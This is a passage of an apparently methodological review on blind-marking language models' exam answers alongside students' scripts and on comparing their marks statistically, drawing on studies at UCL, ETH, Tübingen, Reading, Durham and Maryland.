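Markers who know that a language model wrote an answer may mark it differently from a student's. Some may hunt for mistakes because they distrust chatbots, while others may be impressed and overlook a gap that would have cost a student marks. Unclear answers are the most open to this bias. Bordt and von Luxburg objected to unblinded evaluations because ChatGPT was known for strange answers that a marker has to interpret. A researcher who marks the answers may also hope for a particular result.

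Blind marking spreads markers' mistakes over the model and the students alike, so many of the mistakes cancel out in the comparison, even though the marking itself is no more accurate. For this to work, the model's scripts must look like the students' and reach the markers by the same route. Nobody who knows which scripts are the model's should do any marking.

### Copying and disguising the answers

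The Tübingen students wrote their exam by hand, so Bordt and von Luxburg copied ChatGPT's answers onto the same exam sheets and mixed the script in with about 200 others. Ten teaching assistants marked everything in one room on one day, each taking one exercise. The same person therefore marked the model's answer and every student's answer to that exercise, so a marker's harshness applied to all of them. An assistant who recognised the model could also have affected only one exercise. An observer in the room saw no sign that anyone had noticed, and some students' answers made little more sense than ChatGPT's. The researchers took a needless risk by naming the candidate "Chatama Gopelte", which contains the letters of ChatGPT in order. An anonymous candidate number would have been safer.

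At UCL, the model's five handwritten scripts made up less than 4% of the scripts for each exam. Handwriting removes the bold type, headings and bullet points that often reveal a chatbot's work, but the person copying may misread a symbol or, if they know the mathematics, correct a wrong sign without noticing. A second person, who will not be marking, should check each copy against the original response. Sharing the copying among several people also helps, because five scripts in the same handwriting would look odd.

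Copying out a model's answers does not hide their content. In UCL's Integration exam, a marker who saw the same third-year theorem in several first-year scripts might have suspected collusion or a chatbot. Walker and colleagues do not report asking the markers whether they suspected anything.

Typed exams need less work. At Reading, Scarfe and colleagues pasted short answers into the online form. For essays, they varied the document style between submissions and deleted the reference lists that GPT-4 sometimes added against instructions.

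The ETH students typeset their solutions in LaTeX, so the model's answers could stay in LaTeX too. Ding and colleagues found the raw answers easy to tell from students' work, so they edited them. They deleted restated questions, surplus headings and passages outlining the model's reasoning before the solution, and turned bullet points into ordinary paragraphs unless a list was the natural format.

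### When editing changes the answer

Deleting a restated question is harmless because restating it earns no marks. Turning bullet points into paragraphs is riskier. If a model lists "n is even" and "n² is divisible by 4" as separate facts, an editor who joins them with "so" adds a logical step that the model did not state, and that step may earn a mark in a proof.

Cutting the model's preliminary thinking can raise or lower the mark. It could raise the mark by removing a false statement that a marker would have penalised, or lower it by removing the only explanation of a later step. Ding and colleagues describe what they removed as unnecessary, but deciding this requires judging the mathematics as well as the style.

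A reasonable rule is to allow an edit only if a marker following the scheme would give the same mark with or without it. Someone who knows the scheme but will not mark the exam can check each edit against this rule, and the researchers should publish both the original and edited answers. They can also reduce the need for edits by prompting the model to write continuous prose without repeating the question.

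The same rule applies to deliberate errors, such as the spelling and grammar mistakes in the Maryland plan. If someone adds these to the finished answer instead of asking the model to make them, the model only has to answer the legal question, and the researchers know exactly which errors were added on purpose.

### Studies in which the markers knew

At Durham, the academics in charge of each module marked PDFs of the models' answers. They knew the answers came from models, because Yeadon and Halliday had asked them to note where a model lacked information it needed. These academics also mark the students' exams, which helps to keep the standard the same. But they marked the models' answers separately, in some cases years after the students had sat the paper, and their standards may have shifted. It is impossible to tell whether this raised or lowered the models' marks.

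The Tübingen researchers tested GPT-4 after the main experiment, using the same mark scheme but no blinding. It scored 3.5 points more out of 40 than GPT-3.5 had. Marking GPT-3.5's answers again without blinding would have let the researchers estimate how much of that gain came from the marking. None of the main studies had the same answers marked both ways, so their results can't be used to estimate the size of the bias.

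Partial blinding is enough for some purposes. The EPFL staff knew that every answer came from a model, but not which model or prompt had produced it, so their marks are a fair basis for comparing prompts but not for comparing a model with students.

In 2025 the Maryland professors graded o3's answers on the same curve as their students', but not fully blind. According to TaxProf Blog, they planned for the law school's registrar to paste the next model's answers into the normal exam software. This is a good arrangement for any university because a registrar's office does no marking and often assigns the anonymous exam numbers already. It can keep the list of which scripts are the model's until all the marks are final.

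### Checking whether the blinding worked

Ding and colleagues told the ETH graders about the experiment after the grading. The grader of one exercise had been suspicious while marking. All the others said they could not tell the models' answers from the students', even after learning which were which. This is encouraging, but graders may be reluctant to admit a suspicion they did not report. The researchers could also have given the results without the suspicious grader's exercise, to show whether it made any difference.

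Asking markers to guess before they learn which scripts are the model's is more informative. Once the marks are final, the researchers tell the markers that some scripts came from a model and ask each of them to pick the most likely ones. Suppose five of 133 scripts are the model's and a marker picks five. By luck alone, the marker would find at least one of the model's scripts about 18% of the time, but two or more only about 1% of the time. A marker who finds two has probably noticed a difference between the model's scripts and the students'.

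Markers who suspect a model wrote a script should also give their reasons. If they suspected it because it was unusually good, the high mark may have led to the guess, rather than the guess influencing the mark. A reason such as "it used bullet points throughout" suggests that the disguise failed. The researchers can then ask another marker who doesn't know about the suspicion to mark the script again.

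The Reading study, often cited as evidence that markers cannot recognise AI answers, measured only how often markers flagged them. Scarfe and colleagues counted a submission as detected if the marker flagged it for any kind of poor academic practice or misconduct. Markers flagged four of the 63 submissions, so 94% went undetected. With so few submissions, a 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 2.5% to 15%. Only two of the flags mentioned AI, so by a stricter definition 97% went undetected.

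In summer 2023 the school gave markers guidance to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, material not taught on the module, and references that did not support the claims. Some markers also put the exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious ones. All four flagged submissions were short answers. None of the 17 essays was flagged, although the essay system also compared each submission with a large database of existing texts.

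These figures are weak evidence that the marks were unbiased. A marker who suspects a chatbot can lower the mark without filing a report, which takes time and requires evidence. The published detection rates also cover only GPT-4's submissions. If markers also flagged 6% of students' work, their flags would show no ability to recognise AI.

Scarfe and colleagues left the four flagged submissions out of their grade comparisons. Dropping four of 63 cannot change the average much, but dropping flagged scripts from a smaller study is risky because they may be unusually good or bad. Having them marked again keeps the sample complete.

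### How much markers disagree

In one exercise, the Tübingen assistant missed a partial mistake by ChatGPT. Marking it down would have lowered the total from 20.5 to 20, exactly the pass mark. Bordt and von Luxburg reported the error but kept the original total. That was the right choice, because the assistants presumably missed some of the students' mistakes too, and correcting only ChatGPT's script would have held it to a stricter standard than the students.

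The best evidence on how far markers differ comes from exams that two people marked independently. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 answers to mock versions of GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16. They measured agreement between the two examiners with quadratic weighted kappa:

1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

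Kappa is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce. If the average squared difference between the marks is 2, and pairing them at random would give 12.5, kappa is 1 − 2/12.5 = 0.84. The examiners' kappa was 0.84 in mathematics, 0.69 in science and 0.65 in English, although the English figure comes from only eight questions.

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, report that in a computer vision exam with 570 students, two graders' totals for the same student differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The average ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 depending on the pair of graders, so a student's mark depended partly on who graded the exam.

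This difference can be converted into a typical error for one grader. If the two graders' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average size of the difference between their marks is

2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ.

Therefore σ ≈ 2.61/1.13 ≈ 2.3 marks out of 35, or about 6.6 out of 100. An error of that size could easily move a script from an upper second to a first. Averaging two markers' scores reduces it to 6.6/√2 ≈ 4.7. The error may be smaller if a different person marks each question, because harsh and lenient markers partly balance out.

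Essays are much harder to mark consistently. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five experienced markers each read 60 scripts of short physics essays. Pairs of markers differed by an average of 6.8 marks out of 100, and their rankings of the scripts had a correlation of only 0.05. Ranking was harder because the marks were bunched together and went up in steps of five, but a model's percentile rank based on one of these markers would still be close to random. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites higher correlations, from 0.47 to 0.93, between first and second markers in the compulsory units of a psychology degree.

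Some marking errors favour the model even when marking is blind. The ETH graders struggled with arguments that were wrong but confident and well organised, because disproving them took much longer than checking a correct solution. If models write such arguments more often than students do, a hurried marker will give the models more undeserved credit. The graders also did not always deduct marks for unjustified claims, because the mark scheme had no penalty for them. Ding and colleagues point out that the same scheme applied to everyone, but it still helps whichever candidates make more unjustified claims.

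### When to mark twice

Double marking is most useful for essays and long proofs. It also matters when the study has only one or two scripts from the model, or when the model's result is close to a grade boundary that the researchers plan to report. It adds little for short questions with a precise mark scheme.

The second marker should not see the first marker's marks or comments. The researchers should also have a random sample of students' scripts marked twice, because a second marker who received only the model's scripts would know that a model wrote them. The sample also shows how much markers disagree on this exam. If two marks differ by more than an agreed amount, a third person can settle the difference.

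Ordinary quality checks are not a substitute for a second, independent mark. At Reading, all the markers on a module first graded a few of the same submissions and agreed on a standard. A moderator later read a random selection of the work, along with the fails and anything a marker had flagged. This helps keep marking consistent, but it gives no estimate of the error because the moderator does not mark each script again. The ETH course went further by having PhD-level graders review the first round of marking, but people tend to leave an existing mark alone unless it is clearly wrong.

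### Valid methods from outside the course

Models often use methods that the students have not learned, so the lecturer should decide before marking starts how much credit those methods earn. Many are just other ways to reach the answer. For example, if a question asks for a proof of a formula and the lecturer expected induction, a correct counting argument deserves full marks unless the question required induction.

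Other methods assume what students are supposed to prove. For example, students might have to show that sin x / x approaches 1 as x approaches 0. L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom of the fraction with their derivatives, gives cos 0 / 1 = 1 in one line. But the usual proof that the derivative of sin x is cos x depends on this limit, so the argument is circular. A marker can reasonably give it very little credit.

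The hardest arguments to mark are valid and not circular but use a much stronger theorem than the course provides. If neither the exam instructions nor the prompt said which results candidates may quote, markers can give two marks. The official mark follows the department's usual practice and is used to compare the model with students. The second mark depends only on whether the argument is correct and complete, regardless of what the course covered. In UCL's Integration exam, a second mark would have shown how much of the model's low average was due to using results from outside the course.

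### Marking by another model

Marking by a language model costs far less than marking by staff, and some results look impressive. On the GCSE answers, the best model in each subject agreed with the examiners at least as closely as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.86 in mathematics and 0.75 in English. Fox and colleagues, who reported this, all work for Medly AI, and the data came from the company's own mock exams. On the computer vision exam, the best model's totals differed from the two graders' average by a mean of 1.64 marks. The graders differed from each other by 2.61 marks, but this comparison favours the model because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. Habibullah and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test that treated the model as a third grader, and it still beat a human grader by about half a mark.

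University essays and coursework gave worse results. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. All three gave marks too close to the middle of the scale. On average, their combined marks were 11.6 points too high for work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for firsts. A 10-point difference in staff marks between two assignments shrank to about 2.5 or 3 points. At that rate, if staff would mark a model's scripts 20 points above the students', machine marking would show a lead of only five or six points.

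Using several models as markers did not solve the problem. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement with staff also varied by university. The best kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, so a department can't rely on a test of machine marking done at another university.

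Structured questions suit machine marking better. Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark 771 answers to Durham physics exam questions without seeing the official solutions. The models' rankings of the answers correlated at 0.61 to 0.69 with those of the staff who had set the questions, but the models' average error was still between 20% and 25% of the marks available. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all the answers, and the researchers expect machine marking to do no better, and possibly worse, on students' work.

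Yeadon and colleagues also used 1,151 school and textbook questions to test how giving the models a solution affected their marking. The correct solution reduced every model's error. A deliberately false one, with a mistake such as a changed sign or an answer ten times too large, raised the average error to between 22% and 38% of the marks. On five multi-mark questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had judged fully correct. A misprint in a mark scheme could therefore spoil every machine mark for that question, whereas a human marker would probably notice if all the best students seemed to get it wrong.

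The correct solution helped less when an answer was right but looked different. All five models gave a mark of zero to nine fully correct answers when they had no solution, and to 12 when they had one. In one case without a solution, they rejected 9.361 yards, apparently because they expected 9.4. A model taking the exam could lose marks in the same way for using an unusual but valid method.

The greatest concern for an exam study is that a machine marker may treat AI-written answers differently from students' answers. In the physics essays, human markers who did not know who had written each essay gave students' work an average of 66.2 and AI-written work 66.4. The models that marked the essays gave lower marks to the AI-written ones under nearly all conditions. When they marked without guidance, their combined error was 5.4 marks larger on the AI-written essays than on the students'. Such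 a bias would distort the comparison as badly as the favouritism one might expect.

Small changes to the marking instructions can also have large effects. Habibullah and colleagues added three sentences telling models to mark harshly, including one that forbade partial credit for code that did not run. Of 17 models with downloadable weights, 14 became far too inaccurate to use, and three of those gave almost everyone zero. The leading commercial models marked more harshly but remained usable.

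Studies should therefore report marks given by staff. A model can also be used to check the marking of structured questions, if its marks first agree well with staff marks on a sample of student and AI answers from the same exam. A person should review any answer where the model's mark differs sharply from the official one. Agreement is only limited evidence that a mark is right, because the model and the marker may have missed the same plausible mistake.

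### Permission, workload and students' grades

In blind marking, staff take part in an experiment without knowing it, so the researchers need approval from someone else. Walker and colleagues had approval from a UCL research ethics committee, and the head of department agreed to the extra marking. At Reading, the head of the ethics committee classed the study as quality assurance, which did not need a full ethics application. Scarfe and colleagues then got permission from the pro-vice-chancellor for education, the teaching deans and the head of school, among others. They did not ask the markers for consent, but explained the study to them afterwards in two sessions.

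After the grading was complete, the ETH researchers asked the graders for permission to use their marks, and all of them agreed. Asking afterwards keeps the grading blind and still gives graders a real choice, provided that refusing is easy and the researchers will discard the marks of anyone who does. A department could also announce at the start of the year that it sometimes tests its grading with artificial scripts, without saying when, but this warning may make graders more suspicious of genuine students.

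Researchers should avoid exposing individual markers' mistakes. Because each Tübingen assistant marked a single exercise, colleagues could easily work out who had missed ChatGPT's error. Reporting errors only for the whole exam would protect the markers but give readers less detail.

Machine marking usually means sending students' work to an outside company. Corsi and colleagues first obtained written consent from every student and removed identifying information. Their sample therefore contained only volunteers' work, which may differ from that of the whole class.

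The extra marking can take many hours. At the EPFL rate of about five minutes per answer, the 165 responses in the UCL study would have taken roughly 14 hours, and probably longer because each UCL question had several parts. The University of Reading paid extra markers and included only exams for which it could arrange them. Without such help, staff have to do the extra marking in the busiest weeks of the year and may give students' scripts less attention.

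The model's scripts must come out of the results before the department scales any marks. Suppose 40 students average 62, and the department adds the same number of marks to every script to bring the average up to 65. Each student should gain 3 marks. If two of the model's scripts, each with a mark of 90, are still in the list, the average is

(40 × 62 + 2 × 90) / 42 ≈ 63.3,

and each student gains only 1.7. On a curve that allows a fixed number of top grades, a strong script from the model could take one of them from a student. UCL avoided this problem because it did not scale the marks on these exams.

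The registrar, or whoever else holds the list, should remove the model's scripts from class rankings, prize lists and the samples that go to external examiners, and close any fake student accounts. They should also be ready to stop a misconduct case if a marker reports one of the model's scripts. Removing the scripts cannot undo their influence on the markers, who may have judged an average student more harshly after reading an excellent answer from the model. Keeping the model's scripts to a small share of the pile and placing them at random limits this effect.

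## Comparing the model's marks with the students'

The simplest comparison is between the model's average mark and the students'. How much a gap of a few marks means depends on whether the researchers want to draw conclusions about one year's class, similar students or other exams.

### The UCL marks

Over the eight UCL exams, the model averaged 71.1 and the 128 students averaged 69.1, according to Walker and colleagues. The table gives the averages for each module, with standard deviations in brackets.

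| Module | Model | Students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 (3.4) | 69.4 (16.8) | +4.8 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 (3.5) | 75.4 (14.2) | +1.4 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 (6.5) | 70.6 (15.4) | −7.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 (4.4) | 66.8 (24.8) | −13.0 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 (3.6) | 74.0 (15.0) | −12.6 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 (3.1) | 65.5 (16.4) | +6.1 |
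| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 (4.9) | 63.7 (15.5) | +22.5 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 (4.4) | 67.2 (19.0) | +14.2 |
| All eight | 71.1 (1.5) | 69.1 (15.1) | +2.0 |

The averages, standard deviations and two significance tests come from the UCL paper. The gaps, and the intervals, correlations and ranks below, were recalculated from its published figures.

The near-tie overall conceals large gaps in both directions. The standard error of a module's gap combines the uncertainty in both averages. In Multivariable Calculus, with 128 students and five responses to each question, it is

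√(15.5²/128 + 4.9²/5) ≈ 2.6,

and the 22.5-mark gap is almost nine times as large. In five of the modules the gap is more than three standard errors, and only in Calculus and Probability is it less than two. The model was clearly ahead in some subjects and clearly behind in others, including Integration, where it used theorems from beyond the course. These leads and deficits nearly cancel in the overall average.

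### What the published test compares

Walker and colleagues used a t-test to check whether the overall gap could be due to chance. The test divides the gap by the standard error of the students' average:

2.0 / (15.1/√128) ≈ 1.5.

If the true averages were equal, a ratio at least this far from zero would occur about 13% of the time (p = 0.13). This is above the usual 5% cutoff, so the difference was not statistically significant.

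The calculation treats the model's average as exact, although it comes from only five responses to each question and has a standard error of about 0.69. Combining the two standard errors gives √(1.33² + 0.69²) ≈ 1.50, which raises p to about 0.17. The change is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the students' marks.

The students' average is uncertain only if the claim is about what students like these would score. The figure 15.1/√128 describes how much that average would vary if UCL repeatedly drew 128 students from the same large pool. If the claim is about the 128 students who sat the exams, their average is known to be 69.1, and the only error left is the model's, which is 0.69. The gap is about three times that, which is too large to be explained by a lucky set of responses. Walker and colleagues treat the class as an entire population when they calculate standard deviations,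 but as a sample in their t-test.

Neither calculation allows for the choice of exams. To estimate how the model would compare with students on similar first-year modules, researchers can treat the eight modules as a sample. The gaps average 2.05 marks with a standard deviation of 12.6, so the standard error of the average is 12.6/√8 ≈ 4.5. With only eight values, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors, or about 10.5 marks, on each side. The interval for the model's true lead therefore runs from −8.5 to +12.6 marks. Allowing for the choice of students too would add at most about half a mark at each end.

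This interval is based on the eight modules rather than the 33 questions because questions on one exam share a topic and conventions about what candidates may assume, so the model's results on them tend to rise and fall together. Treating the questions as independent would make the interval too narrow. Qiu measured the effect of ignoring such links on school mathematics problems. Intervals that treated 100 problems as independent contained the true score 99% of the time when every problem came from a different template, but only 51% of the time when the problems came from ten templates. Resampling whole templates raised the 51% to 85%, still short of the intended 95%. The interval of ±10.5 is also approximate because there are only eight modules.

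Miller recommends comparing two models through their differences on each question, but this narrows the interval only if the same questions are hard for both candidates. Across the UCL modules, the correlation between the model's averages and the students' was about −0.27. With eight modules this could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the agreement that would make pairing useful. The gaps between the two sets of averages varied more than the model's averages did (12.6 against 10.9). The students' averages covered a narrow range, from 63.7 to 75.4, so they are a poor guide to which subjects were hard for the model.

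### Testing whether two averages are close

Walker and colleagues call the two averages "statistically indistinguishable", which readers can easily take to mean equal. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or its data too variable to detect one. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found that 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", almost always because a test was non-significant.

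An equivalence test directly tests the claim that the model's marks and the students' differ by too little to matter. The researchers first set lower and upper bounds by deciding how large a difference would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true difference is at or below the lower bound and one against the possibility that it is at or above the upper bound. If both tests reject these possibilities, the researchers can conclude that the true difference lies between the bounds.

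Most UK degree classes are 10 marks wide, so half a class, or 5 marks, is a reasonable bound for an exam. For a claim about similar students on the same eight exams, the two ratios are

(2.05 + 5)/1.50 ≈ 4.7 and (2.05 − 5)/1.50 ≈ −2.0.

Each of the two test statistics must be more than about 1.66 away from zero in the right direction, and both are. An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error.

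| Claim about | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| These students on these exams | 0.69 | +0.7 to +3.4 | +0.9 to +3.2 |
| Similar students on these exams | 1.50 | −0.9 to +5.0 | −0.4 to +4.5 |
| These students on similar modules | 4.5 | −8.5 to +12.6 | −6.4 to +10.5 |

On these eight exams, the model scored slightly higher than this class on average, by less than half a degree class. When the comparison is generalized to similar students taking the same exams, the difference is not significant, and the averages are equivalent within 5 marks. When it is generalized to similar modules, the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence, which Lakens calls undetermined. None of these intervals accounts for how a different prompt could change the model's marks.

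Settling the last case would take many more exams. Using Lakens's formula, a study with an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence needs about

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (12.6/5)² ≈ 54

modules, even if the true difference is zero. A three-year degree with eight modules a year has only 24. A bound of 10 marks would reduce the number to about 14, but a difference just under that bound could still be almost a whole degree class.

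Researchers should fix the bound before they see any marks. For similar students on the UCL exams, a bound of 5 marks demonstrates equivalence but a bound of 4 doesn't, so someone who chose the bound afterwards could get either answer. Fixing bounds in advance is part of the method that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts to detect changes in models' behaviour. Lakens suggests that researchers without a natural bound use the smallest difference their study could reliably detect. Researchers using exams rarely need this fallback because grade boundaries already show which differences matter to students.

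### Two different kinds of spread

The model's average over the eight exams had a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 15.1 for the students' averages. Walker and colleagues found this difference in spread overwhelmingly significant and called the model's performance "remarkably consistent". The students' figure measures how much students differ from one another, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is ten times as consistent as a single student.

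But the 1.5 describes how much one candidate's average would vary over repeated attempts at the same exams, while the 15.1 describes differences between 128 people, some of whom know far more mathematics than others. A fair counterpart to the 1.5 would be the variation in one student's average over repeated attempts, without any learning in between. Nobody measured that, and it would be hard to do because students remember the questions.

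It would be fair to compare the 15.1 with the spread between different models. GPT-4o and o1-preview were 16 percentage points apart on one ETH exam and 36 on the other.

Averaging over eight exams also affects the two spreads differently. The model's responses are independent of one another, so good and bad luck tend to cancel. If students' marks were independent between modules in the same way, the spread of their averages would be the square root of the summed squares of the module standard deviations, divided by eight:

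√2,431 / 8 ≈ 6.2.

The actual spread was 15.1 because students who do well in one module tend to do well in the others. The published figures imply how strong this tendency is. The eight student standard deviations add up to 137.1, and if every pair of modules had the same correlation ρ, then

64 × 15.1² = 2,431 + ρ × (137.1² − 2,431),

which gives ρ ≈ 0.74. Walker and colleagues make the same point in words, attributing most of the contrast to independent responses on one side and highly correlated marks on the other. They also note that the model's marks varied less than the students' on individual questions, but that comparison again sets one candidate's repeated attempts against the differences between people.

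Consistency can also mean doing about equally well in every subject, and here the model compares badly. Suppose each student's eight marks are expressed as gaps from the module averages. A student who is always 10 marks above average is perfectly even by this measure. The UCL figures imply that a typical student's gaps had a standard deviation of

√((2,431 − 8 × 15.1²)/7) ≈ 9.3 marks,

compared with 12.6 for the model. The model was therefore more uneven across subjects than a typical student, although the Python question in Multivariable Calculus and the missing course information in Integration account for some of that.

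The 1.5 figure is directly relevant to UCL's question about unsupervised exams. If every student handed in the model's unedited answers, nearly all their averages would fall within about 3 marks of 71, and the class ranking would depend on luck.

### From marks to ranks

A percentile rank shows where the model's mark falls within a class, since a mark of 71 could be near the top of one class and near the bottom of another. Researchers with access to the students' marks can count how many fall below the model's. Readers of the UCL paper can estimate the rank by assuming that the marks follow a normal distribution, as Martínez did for first-time bar exam candidates. They subtract the students' mean from the model's mark, divide by the students' standard deviation and look up the result in a normal table. In Integration, for example, −13.0/24.8 ≈ −0.52, and about 30% of a normal distribution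 lies below that point.

| Module | Model's average | Estimated percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 93 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 77 |
| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 61 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 54 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 32 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 30 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 20 |
| All eight | 71.1 | 55 |

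The model's lowest mark was in Integration, but its lowest rank was in Logic and Linear Algebra, where it scored 7.6 marks more. Students found Integration harder and their marks were much more spread out, so the model still ranked above a fair number of them despite its poor mark. Walker and colleagues describe the model's attainment in mathematical logic as strong. If so, it presumably lost marks on other parts of that module, and the question-level marks would show where.

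The model's overall average of 71.1 is a first-class mark but only just above the middle of the class. By the same approximation, nearly half the students also averaged 70 or more. Both "first-class" and "slightly above average" describe the model's result accurately, but a report that used only one would mislead readers.

These ranks are rough because exam marks are rarely normally distributed. In Integration, a normal distribution with the students' average and standard deviation would put 9% of them above 100. Marks often have a long tail of very low scores, which pulls the average below the median, the mark of the middle student. For example, if ten students scored 20, 45, 70, 72, 74, 75, 76, 78, 80 and 82, their average would be 67.2 and the standard deviation 18.5. The normal approximation would place a model that scored 71 at the 58th percentile, even though it beat only three of the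 ten students. If the UCL averages have a similar tail, the model's overall rank could be below the 50th percentile.

Variation in the model's answers also makes its rank uncertain. The 95% interval for its overall average, 69.7 to 72.5, corresponds to ranks from about 52 to 59. The range is much wider for a single script. In Groups and Matrices, where the model's marks varied most, one script could plausibly rank from about the 10th to the 64th percentile.

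Tied marks cause a different problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the model at the 85th percentile on AP Biology, a US exam that high-school students take for university credit, even though it earned the top grade of 5. The other 15% of candidates also got a 5, so nobody could rank higher when the percentile counts only candidates with lower grades. A lower grade can also cover a broad band of candidates. Martínez notes that GPT-4's grade in AP English Language covered the 14th to 44th percentiles. Marks out of 100 produce fewer ties, but a department that awards only certain marks will still have many. Researchers can report both the percentage of students who scored below the model and the percentage who tied with it.

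Some researchers may want to know whether the model's mark would be unusual for a student, which is different from asking whether it beats the average. Psychologists have a version of the t-test for comparing one person with a group. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people with face blindness, uses it to decide whether a participant's score is outside the normal range. For a mark x and a group of n people with average x̄ and standard deviation s,

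t = (x − x̄) / (s√((n + 1)/n)).

In Multivariable Calculus this gives 22.5/(15.5 × √(129/128)) ≈ 1.45. About 7.5% of similar students would do at least as well as the model, or nine or ten in a class of this size. The model's average was almost nine standard errors above the students' average, but would not be unusual as one student's mark.

### Marks and ranks at ETH

Ding and colleagues report marks and ranks for two take-home exams. They used the best of three responses to each exercise as the model's answer.

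| | First exam | Second exam |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o: mark | 46% | 56% |
| GPT-4o: percentage of students beaten | 17.65% | 6.45% |
| o1-preview: mark | 62% | 92% |
| o1-preview: percentage of students beaten | 36.03% | 58.07% |

GPT-4o scored ten points more on the second exam, but its rank fell by almost two-thirds. The second exam was easier, and the students' marks rose by more than GPT-4o's did. The fall in rank suggests that GPT-4o was worse at the topics on the second exam, although its marks alone might suggest that it was better at them.

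The course staff had already allowed for the easier questions by setting a higher pass mark. GPT-4o was four points below the pass mark both times, but its rank fell. Comparing a model's score with the pass mark shows whether its answers meet the staff's standard, while its rank shows how many students did worse. o1-preview scored 92% but beat only 58% of the class, because many students were also close to full marks.

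The ETH percentages match whole numbers of scripts only if the totals are 136 and 124, each two more than the number of students. Ding and colleagues therefore seem to have ranked each model among all the scripts, including the other model's. Leaving out the models' scripts would probably change the ranks by less than half a percentage point. But in a class of 20, two extra scripts could shift a rank by several points, so researchers should count only students.

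A very hard exam can produce the reverse, a low mark with a high rank. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 marks for questions without images. If it had done equally well on the questions with images, it would have scored 77 out of 360, or 21%. Candidates needed about 70 marks to reach the top 20% and 97 to reach the top 10%, so GPT-4's projected rank was between the 80th and 90th percentiles. This projection is generous because models of that period often struggled with images, and losing eight marks would have put GPT-4 outside the top 20%.

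### What to report

The most useful data to publish are the marks for each question, with one row for each of the model's responses and the average and distribution for the students. Readers can then see whether most of a lead came from one question, as it may have from the programming question at UCL. They can also recalculate the result without any question they consider unfair.

Every interval should come with a statement of what variation it covers. "71.1 ± 1.4" covers variation in the model's responses on these eight exams, while "a lead of 2 ± 10.5" also covers the choice of modules. Otherwise, readers will tend to apply the narrow interval to the broader claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

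*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to publish the statistical uncertainty of any human baseline and any important differences between the tests given to the model and to people. For a university exam, the students' marks are the human baseline, and those differences include the time limit, the materials and whether anyone supervised the students.

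*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), a study of the legal citation exams that US law reviews use to select student editors, reports its results in a compact format that would also suit universities. For each exam, it lists the model's raw score, its percentile rank, the number of people who took the exam and the approximate score needed for selection, where the law review supplied the data. A university study would replace the selection score with the pass mark and the first-class threshold. For example, an entry for UCL's Multivariable Calculus exam might give an average mark of 86.2 (standard error 2.2), an estimated rank of 93 among 128 students, and thresholds of 40 and 70.

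Departments should also publish the full distribution of the cohort's marks, so that readers can check the model's rank. In a small class, this could identify individual students, particularly those with the highest or lowest marks. The department can instead publish the number of students in each five-mark band, along with the exact numbers who scored below the model and the same as it.

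## What the studies found from 2023 to 2026

An exam mark applies only to the model researchers tested, and companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies. The table lists the results in the order of testing. All but one come from universities' own exams. The exception comes from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), which used a mock version of Thailand's bar exam, a professional qualification that is not part of a degree.

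| Tested | Exam | Model | Model's result | Students' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | Minnesota, law | GPT-3.5 | C+ average | About B+ average |
| February 2023 | Tübingen, algorithms | GPT-3.5 | 20.5 out of 40 | 23.9 average |
| March 2023 | Tübingen, algorithms | GPT-4 | About 24 out of 40, not blind | 23.9 average |
| 2023 | Durham, physics | GPT-3.5 | 38.6% | Not given for the same papers |
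| 2023 | Durham, physics | GPT-4 | 49.4% | Module averages mostly well above GPT-4's |
| Summer 2023 | Reading, psychology | GPT-4 | Mostly upper seconds and firsts | Lower in years 1 and 2, higher in year 3 |
| Autumn 2023 | Maryland, law | GPT-4-turbo | B+ to D | Not reported |
| Spring 2025 | Maryland, law | o3 | A+ to B | Graded on the same curve |
| Early 2026 | Thai mock bar exam | Eight models | 13.12 out of 30 on average | 12.04 average |
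| Spring 2026 | Maryland, law | GPT-5.5 | A+ to B+ | Not reported |

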